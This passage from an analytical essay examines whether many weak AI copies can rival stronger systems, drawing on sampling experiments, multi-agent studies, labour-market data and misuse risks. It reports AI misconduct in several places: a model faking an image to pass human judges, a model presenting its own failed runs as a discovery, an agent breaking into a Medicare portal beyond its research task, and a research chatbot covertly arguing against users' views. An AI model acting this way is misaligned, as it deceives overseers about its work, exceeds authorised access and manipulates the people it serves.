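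1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

If a fifth of a job has to be done one step at a time, a thousand copies finish the job about five times as fast as one copy, and a million copies are hardly any faster than a thousand.

He ranks size above quantity because of limits on communication. A processor divided into ten parts that can exchange only a little information will do no better than the original on any problem, and much worse on many. He guesses that ten times as many researchers, each with a brain a fifth of the normal size, would probably achieve less than the original group. He admits that this involves "considerable handwaving".

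The nearest thing to an experiment in Yudkowsky's paper is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars and another master advised the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Numbers clearly helped the team play much better than its best members could have alone, but not well enough to beat Kasparov. Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which he says weakens the evidence substantially.

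A team of AIs could copy its best player's skill into every member, which would make the team more skilled but not more varied. Five thousand copies of a mediocre player would know the same openings and tend to overlook the same replies, whereas a crowd of people brings different ideas.

Hanson answered that a model can leave out larger or better minds without treating them as negligible. The ranking is informal, and it compares ways of using a given amount of computing power. An owner who cannot yet build a better mind may still gain a great deal from running more copies of the one available. The chimpanzee example is also an extreme case. A million chimpanzees have no chance of proving a theorem because no single chimpanzee has any, but a weak language model can write something in the form of a proof, and occasionally the proof may be right.

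### Many tries and many steps

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem. If 50 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

Producing about 50 answers can turn a system that almost always fails into one that almost always succeeds, provided somebody can pick out the correct answer. This is easy when the answer is a code that opens a lock or a proof that a computer can check, but much harder when it is a business plan.

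Now suppose that a job has 20 steps, each step has to be right, and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the whole job with a probability of

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

Here a system that is nearly always right on each step usually fails the whole job. If 50 copies each tried the whole job, at least one would again almost always succeed, but identifying it would require a person or program able to check the finished work.

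Checking each step is better still. If a mistake is obvious as soon as it happens and three copies try every step, all three fail only once in 8,000 cases, and the chance of finishing all 20 steps rises to 99.75%. If there is no way to recognise a right answer, a majority vote among the three copies at each step would still raise that chance from 36% to about 86%. Voting works here because each copy is usually right. On the problem with a 5% success rate, correct answers would be rare, and a common mistake could easily win the vote.

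These sums assume that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model often are not. Suppose the 5% is an average over problems of which the model can never solve half and has a 10% chance per try on the other half. Fifty tries at each problem would then solve almost all of the second half and none of the first, so the success rate would be about 50% instead of 92%.

### What repeated sampling achieved

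Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these calculations in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had language models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share solved by at least one attempt. On a set of real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Enough attempts by a weaker model therefore beat one attempt by a stronger system, on a task where automatic tests could check whether a repair worked.

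The 56% figure is also evidence against independence. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each try, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them. Many faults must have been almost impossible for the model, and others fairly easy. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explained the general pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The chance of failing every attempt at a given problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but the average across a collection of problems falls much more slowly, because success is extremely rare on the problems that remain.

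Very weak models were a closer parallel to the chimpanzees. On a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, had a 0.02% success rate with one attempt per problem, but it solved 7.1% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of them even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that the Pythia models had been trained on too little code. Gemma and Pythia are both far below a competent programmer, but on this task Yudkowsky's claim fails for Gemma and holds for Pythia, at least up to 10,000 attempts.

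The same experiments showed how much depends on recognising a correct answer. On mathematics problems without an automatic checker, coverage kept rising as the models made more attempts, but the usual ways of choosing among the answers, such as majority voting or having a second model score each one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

An imperfect checker sets a limit of its own. Suppose a test passes every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones. Among the answers it passes, the share that are really correct depends on the model's success rate on a single try:

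| Success rate on one try | Correct among answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

More attempts produce more answers that pass, but they do not change the shares of those answers that are right and wrong. In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that weaker models more often wrote programs that passed a limited set of tests but failed more thorough ones. They conclude that when the tests are imperfect, no number of attempts by a weak enough model can match a single attempt by a strong one.

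Meyerson and colleagues (2025) tested the second calculation, about long chains of steps, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A system working alone that got one move in a thousand wrong would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 5,000. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without a mistake by giving each copy of a small OpenAI model only one move to decide and having several copies vote on each move until one answer was far enough ahead.

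Large numbers of copies can therefore overcome errors even when the steps of a job must be done in order. But the researchers had supplied the method for solving the puzzle, and every move was equally simple and had one right answer. Dividing the work into steps like these is often the hardest part of a real project.

### Teams compared with single agents

Copies can divide a task among themselves instead of all repeating it. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question among helpers, which search at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's own test of research questions, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, scored 90% higher than Opus 4 working alone. One question asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split the companies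 among its helpers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

That comparison does not show that teamwork caused the gain. Anthropic reports that its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a related test of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. A single agent with more time might have closed part of the gap.

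Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave teams and single agents comparable budgets in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Effect of using a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which divides into separate parts | About 81% better with a central coordinator |
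| Searching the web | 9% better when agents talked directly to one another; almost no change with a coordinator |
| Planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on earlier ones | 39% to 70% worse with every kind of team |

In the planning task, the agents used part of a fixed budget on messages to one another, which left less for the plan itself. By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results also amplified errors 17-fold, while agents with a central coordinator that could catch some of the errors amplified them about fourfold.

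They also found that teams stopped helping, or made results worse, once a single agent could do about 45% of a task. If that threshold holds more widely, running many copies is most useful for systems well below human level and becomes less useful as the systems improve. But the threshold is an average over four tests with a fixed budget, and a developer with spare chips may accept a very inefficient team if it completes the task.

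Teams whose members differ in skill have another weakness. Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, let groups of language models discuss problems freely and compared each group's answer with its best member's. The groups consistently did worse, by up to 38%, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and everyone else's, and larger groups did so more. Human teams in comparable studies have sometimes matched or beaten their best member. A coordinator that handed the question to the expert would have avoided the problem.

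A large programming project shows the difference between divisible and sequential work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. At first there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, so each copy could work on a different one. The next job, compiling the core of the Linux operating system, was one enormous task. Every copy ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' repairs, so 15 of the 16 were adding nothing.

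Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy could look for faults in a different part of the rest. The team produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile Linux, at a cost of around $20,000. Its success depended on plenty of tests, a finished compiler to compare against, and a person who noticed that the work could no longer be divided. Carlini did not run one agent with the same budget, so the project shows what a team can do but not how much the extra copies contributed.

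Together, the experiments support Yudkowsky's ranking for work whose parts depend closely on each other, but count against it for work that can be split into separate parts. Much office work includes both kinds. The labour market evidence bears on how much output companies have gotten from such teams.

### The patchwork hypothesis

A group of weak agents might be able to do work that none of them could finish alone, however long it worked. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of agents, even though no single agent has it, and they call this a patchwork AGI. The researcher Eric Drexler had similarly argued in 2019 that very capable AI is more likely to consist of many limited services than of a single all-purpose agent.

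They compare the network to a company, which can design and sell an aircraft although no employee could do so alone. In their example, one agent takes on the job of producing a financial report and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes programs to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results. The agents differ in ability because developers have given them different tools and instructions, and each task goes to whichever agent is best at it.

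The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to create a market of specialised agents, along with systems that direct work to them. Agents also have some advantages over human employees in working together. They can exchange information very quickly, many are copies of the same model, and one coordinator can manage them all directly, without layers of managers.

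How soon this could happen depends on how easily agents can find and use one another. Developers have introduced shared standards to help, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets them exchange tasks. If connecting a new agent remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow very quickly. Ability might also rise suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator, without any change to the individual agents.

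The patchwork could also include people. This could make the idea trivial, since a group of agents that can ask a person for help already has access to human-level intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a group as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow specialist or physical tasks.

The proposed sign that such a system has arrived is that a network routinely solves problems that none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could also look for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Examining each model before its release would not be enough to detect such a system. Tomašev and colleagues accept that there may be no single moment of arrival, in which case the trend in what groups can do would matter more than any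 threshold.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that groups of agents can do things their members cannot, which the results on financial analysis and the million-move puzzle support for particular tasks. The second is that groups will reach general human ability *before* any single system does, and the evidence for this is much weaker. A single agent in 2026 can search, read documents and write programs, so it can attempt the whole financial report on its own. Developers have been adding the missing abilities to individual models about as fast as anyone has learned to combine specialists.

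A network also cannot supply an ability that all its members lack. If every agent is poor at learning from experience, sending the task to a different agent does not help. The network might partly compensate by keeping shared notes, as a company keeps files after employees leave. But someone has to judge what to record and when a note no longer applies, and current systems also do this badly.

The most direct evidence against the hypothesis would be a single model that matched people across the full range of cognitive tasks while networks of weaker models still could not. It would also count against the hypothesis if controlled comparisons showed the advantage of teams continuing to shrink as their members improved, as the 45% threshold suggests it might. So would a persistent failure to make good use of the best member, because the whole proposal relies on routing work to the right agent.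 Evidence in its favour would be a network of weak agents that outperformed the best single model on many unrelated kinds of task, with the same computing budget and without a person dividing up the work. The experiments so far have covered only a few kinds of task, and in most of them people designed the team.

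## Effects on work and output

An employer can gain from a machine that does a task worse than a person would if the machine is cheap enough and its mistakes don't cost too much. Large numbers of such machines would take over some tasks, make the remaining human tasks more valuable and leave people with more checking to do. Most of the evidence so far comes from programmers and freelancers who work almost entirely on computers.

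### So-so automation

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a set of tasks and explain that automating some of them has opposing effects on the demand for workers. People lose the tasks that machines take over. But production also becomes cheaper, and customers and owners spend the savings on other things, some of which people still have to produce. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for companies to adopt. Such technology, like automated telephone service, displaces workers but saves very little.

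If a company pays a person $20 to handle a complaint, a machine that does it for $19, including the cost of correcting its mistakes, saves the company $1, and one that does it for $2 saves $18. The person loses $20 of work in both cases, but the cheaper machine leaves 18 times as much money to spend elsewhere. If tasks like this made up 5% of all costs in the economy, the first machine would reduce total costs by 0.25% and the second by 4.5%.

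Sub-human general systems will often be so-so when companies first use them, saving little money, because a company has a reason to switch as soon as the machine is slightly cheaper overall. Further improvements then raise the savings without displacing anyone else from that task.

Cheap machines also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as translating a menu for one tourist. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers beyond what they paid for it. Some of that value comes from uses that displaced no workers.

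### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through freelance work. The projects range from architecture and product design to animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

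In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic published results of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

Better working conditions may explain some of the rise. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But the models had probably improved a great deal too. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 under similar conditions, though with a larger budget.

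Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with other people, and every project came with all the information needed to complete it, so a score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do all the work of a profession.

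### When a machine attempt pays for itself

Suppose a client tries a machine first and hires a person only if the machine fails. The attempt costs *m*, the extra checking costs *c*, the person charges *w*, and the machine succeeds with probability *p*. The average cost is

*m* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*,

which is less than *w* whenever

*p* > (*m* + *c*) ÷ *w*.

Professionals charged an average of $633 for the projects in the Remote Labor Index and took an average of 29 hours, which is about $22 an hour. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each attempt. If checking takes two hours at the same wage, it adds $44. An attempt that uses the full $150 then costs $194 in total, and using Fable 5 breaks even if it succeeds on about 31% of projects (194 ÷ 633).

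The table compares the average cost of trying the machine first with the $633 a person charges. It assumes Fable 5.2 has the same budget as Fable 5.

| Success rate and what happens after a failure | Average cost | Compared with hiring a person |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (Fable 5); a person starts again | $727 | $94 more |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2); a person starts again | $566 | $67 less |
| 41.3%; the checker misses one failure in ten, which then costs $2,000 | $646 | $13 more |
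| 15.8%; a person repairs the failed work for half the usual price | $460 | $173 less |

Whether failed work is a usable draft can therefore matter more than the success rate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the requirements the authors would apply to an employee's work. A manager would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision, and a person had to find and fix each mistake. Epoch AI has handed over one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

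On cheaper projects, the machine has to succeed much more often to break even. The median project price in the Remote Labor Index was $200. If an attempt costs $150 and someone spends an hour checking it, the break-even success rate is 86%, and no model comes near that. The strongest models are still expensive enough for this to matter. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million output tokens cost $40, so $150 buys at most 3.75 million. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

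The machine would probably do about as well on an expensive project as on a cheap one. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that take professionals longer. The models failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some that take a professional a long time in minutes.

Cheaper models could lower the break-even success rate only to 7% on the average project, because checking the work would cost $44 even if the attempt were free. If only an expert charging $100 an hour could check the work, the break-even rate at today's price of $150 per attempt would rise from 31% to 55%. The benefit of running more copies is also limited, because somebody has to check the additional attempts.

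Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects when the client always uses the cheapest method that works. It excludes the cost of failed attempts and checking. If Fable 5.2 cost $150 per attempt and every project cost $633, the client would save about $200 per project by this measure, three times the $67 in the table. The difference is the cost of not knowing beforehand which projects the AI can do.

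### The human steps that remain

Software provides the best evidence of what happens when a machine speeds up only part of a job. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed afterwards.

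One study considered three generations of AI coding tools: programs that suggest the next few lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task by themselves. The first generation increased the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes, by about 40%. The second brought the total increase to 140%, and the third to 180%. The gains were much smaller at the stages closer to a finished product.

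| What the researchers counted | Output with all three generations of tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means with great difficulty. If *A* is the output of the AI step, *H* is human effort on the next step, both start at 1 and they matter equally (an assumption made here for illustration), final output is

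*Y* = ((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3).

Doubling *A* raises final output by 21%, but even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Once the AI step has doubled, a little extra effort on the human step adds more than twice as much to final output as before.

The limit is higher if people move to the bottleneck. If developers stop writing code and spend twice as long on the remaining step, unlimited code raises output about 2.5-fold. That is near the bottom of the twofold-to-eightfold range in Davidson's model when AI does half the tasks. But workers may not receive the extra value. If many former programmers compete to review code, pay for reviewing could fall even as the work becomes more important. The advantage also disappears if AI learns to review code.

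Demirer and colleagues checked whether people were using the additional software. More new apps appeared in major online stores from the middle of 2025, but total use of apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four marketplaces examined. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, where some of the gains could be.

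### More output, more checking

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much AI each developer could use, so He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

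The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. To estimate how much of this increase AI caused, He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after adopting it with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

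The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company also did not have to undo a larger share of the changes later. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in earlier ones, though the 12% figure is statistically uncertain.

Reviewers could not keep up with pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that were reversed stayed stable, which is reassuring, but some faults take longer to appear, and reviewers who look less closely will find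 fewer of them.

Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer each month. If the 1.46-fold estimate is right, AI was responsible for about 14 of the 44 monthly pull requests, at roughly $60 each. That is cheap compared with a programmer's salary, but the $60 doesn't include the cost of reviewers' time.

Machines cannot yet do all the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its results on older models matched those of human judges. On newer models, its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model and seeing its crude shapes, and AI systems are still poor at operating the software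 this requires.

Hong and colleagues describe a mistake that would be just as easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a discovery about what the models could do. A reader of the summary would have had to check the setup to see the problem.

When one person saves time by using AI, someone else often has to check the result. Scientific American reports that some engineers end up helping colleagues who used AI to produce incomplete software. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have also complained that poor AI-written submissions take up their time. According to the same article, junior developers who rely too much on AI may find it harder to understand the code it writes. If so, fewer people will be able to check such code in future.

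### Detecting an effect on jobs

National employment figures do not show how many jobs there would have been without AI. Anthropic explains in its labour market research that trade policy and the business cycle can hide AI's effect on total unemployment. Researchers therefore often compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. For example, teachers are less exposed to AI than people who can do their entire job remotely, because AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. The comparison can still mislead, since a fall in technology jobs might come from higher interest rates or earlier overhiring.

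Companies' explanations for layoffs are not a reliable guide either. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while an employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled because of AI has no layoff to explain. Even a large number of lost jobs could be hard to see in the national figures. The US labour force has about 170 million people, so if 200,000 of them lost their jobs to AI and none found another, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.12 percentage points.

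AI also increases demand for some workers. Stanford HAI reports that demand for AI skills is rising across sectors. But the people who lose work to AI will not always have those skills, so AI could put some people out of work without reducing total employment.

### Christiano's growth forecast

Christiano expects useful but weaker AI systems to arrive before very powerful ones, so in February 2018 he predicted that the weaker systems would already make the economy grow almost as fast as the powerful ones would. His testable forecast is that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

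Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. World output has recently been growing by about 3% a year, which would double it in 23 years. Even optimistic forecasts that don't assume human-level AI are far below 19%. *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, cites some estimates of about 3% growth in the United States, compared with official long-run forecasts of less than 2%.

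History offers some support for the order of events Christiano expects. AI Impacts looked for cases where world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even in the industrial revolution, the slower doubling came first. But estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, and none of these accelerations involved machines that could replace human thought.

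*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total growth. Its effect would become visible only when AI was about to overtake the rest of the economy. The forecast could therefore fail even if the technology had developed slowly.

A reply in the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* works through a case where AI can fully substitute for people. Total output is then human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, the economy grows like this:

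| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between years 1 and 5, and with a little growth in human output it would fully double. The economy therefore meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff just before it doubles in one year. But growth looks ordinary until year 3, so even a slow takeoff may be obvious in economic statistics for only two or three years.

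If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when total output was 1.5, and the forecast would fail. It fails if AI output grows more than about threefold a year. By Todd's figures, revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing faster than that, but revenue is an imperfect measure of AI output, and such growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. The calculation also assumes that AI does not need people. As long as human steps limit output, as they do in software, AI's contribution will grow more slowly than the amount of work it can attempt.

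### Whether the test has begun

Some people think the slow takeoff is already under way. They can point to the spread of generative AI, which according to Stanford HAI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. AI companies' revenue and investment have also risen very quickly. On this view, weaker systems are becoming useful first, as Christiano expected, and the change will appear in economic statistics later. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor quoted by AEI, argued in 2025 that even if AI stopped improving, professions such as medicine and law would spend a decade changing as people learned to use it.

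Others reply that the forecast is about world output, which has not visibly accelerated, so the takeoff it describes has not started. They also doubt that output will double over four years before it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted, if very powerful AI is only a few years away. If output doubled during 2031, for example, the four-year doubling would have to begin by January 2027 for the prediction to hold. If output grew at an ordinary 3% in the first of those four years, it would need to grow by about 25% in each of the other three.

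The second group's reading of the definition is better. Widespread use and high revenue support Christiano's reasons for the forecast, but they are not the growth he predicted. The forecast has not failed either, because it concerns which doubling comes first, and neither has happened. Whether it comes true depends on how long the present stage lasts. If AI still needs people to check its work and make decisions for another decade or two, companies will have time to reorganise around it, and a four-year doubling could come first. If AI can do those steps itself within a few years, the economy may go from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling in between.

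## Harm that weaker systems can do in large numbers

An employer who uses a weak system has to pay someone to check its work, but a criminal can often skip the checking, and an accident can happen even when the system fails at its task. The ability a system needs to do serious damage therefore depends on what it can access, how often it can try, and whether the damage can add up from many small harms or requires a long plan.

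A weak general machine could write a letter, move money, look up how a power station works or talk a stranger into helping, if not very well. A chimpanzee can do none of these things, and it can badly injure only a person who is close by. People have already built the internet and the software the machine would use, its users may give it passwords and act on its advice, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

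If *n* copies each make one attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each success does damage *L*, then

expected damage = *n* × *p* × *L*.

A system that succeeds once in a million attempts will succeed about ten times in ten million. Many attempts can therefore make up for low ability when the attempts are independent and failure has few consequences. They help much less against a defender who notices the first failure and makes the next attempt harder.

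### Fraud and false personas

Fraud consists of many separate attempts. Suppose a swindler takes $500 from each victim. If a person conducts the conversations, at $5 of working time each, the scheme breaks even when one in 100 succeeds. If a machine conducts them for five cents each, it can succeed a hundred times less often, or once in 10,000 conversations, and still break even. The swindler also doesn't need a separate way to check the machine's work, because the money arrives when an attempt succeeds.

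At that break-even rate, a swindler would spend $500,000 on ten million conversations and cheat 1,000 people out of a total of $500,000. The losses grow only as fast as the number of people the swindler can reach, and more conversations give banks and email filters more chances to detect the pattern.

Cheap labour also makes it easier to run social media accounts in the names of invented people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated themselves, so platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm could give each account its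 own slang and posting times, try out many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked.

The main worry in the paper is false consensus. People adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, and a crowd's combined judgement is reliable only if its members judge independently. A thousand accounts run by one operator look like a thousand independent opinions. Swarms could also harass a journalist or politician until the target withdrew from public life. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend largely on whether platforms reward whatever attracts the most attention.

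Earlier campaigns give some reason to doubt how much fake accounts influence people. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, ran fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or voter turnout. But according to the 2025 paper, the campaign also aimed to spread distrust, and AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that come with human staff.

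In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people supply strategy and local knowledge while machines supply volume and translation. The machines in such a team can be weak because people do the tasks they are bad at. Small models on ordinary computers can already make short political messages in a persona's voice cheaper to produce, although nobody has tested these models in a real campaign. One state-backed campaign published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

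The same paper suggests how a swarm could influence national debate without persuading many people directly. Only about 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and teachers who shape that debate. If these professionals mistake posts from fake accounts for public opinion, they may repeat the mistake on the radio and in conversation to people who have never seen the accounts.

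Some influence campaigns now appear to target chatbots. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states, which researchers say is meant to make chatbots favour particular candidates. A system that is worse than a good reporter could easily write thousands of passable local stories.

### What covert persuasion achieved

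The best field evidence suggests that covert persuasion by AI has little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and people in one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

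| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words in the sentences that named the policy, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot mentioned the policy in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings.

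Lack of exposure does not fully explain the result. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for who had actually received a covert argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with few, but their views moved no further. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

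This experiment tested one chatbot rather than a swarm. The chatbot had to wait for a suitable subject, whereas a swarm's false personas can join arguments already under way and seem to agree with one another. But people can ignore strangers online even more easily than they can ignore their own assistant, and the 2016 Twitter campaign also failed to reach most users. Both results suggest that getting people's attention is harder than producing the message, and adding copies mainly produces more messages.

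The chatbot also ran on two persuasive models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test, both changed people's views substantially in one open conversation. A weaker system would probably do no better at covert persuasion. The experiment is less reassuring about close elections, where an effect of this size could matter, or about companies that train a model specifically to persuade.

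### Agents that exceed their instructions

An AI agent can also do damage that its operator doesn't intend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian institution. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files.

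OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor" because the files held only combined statistics. The agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

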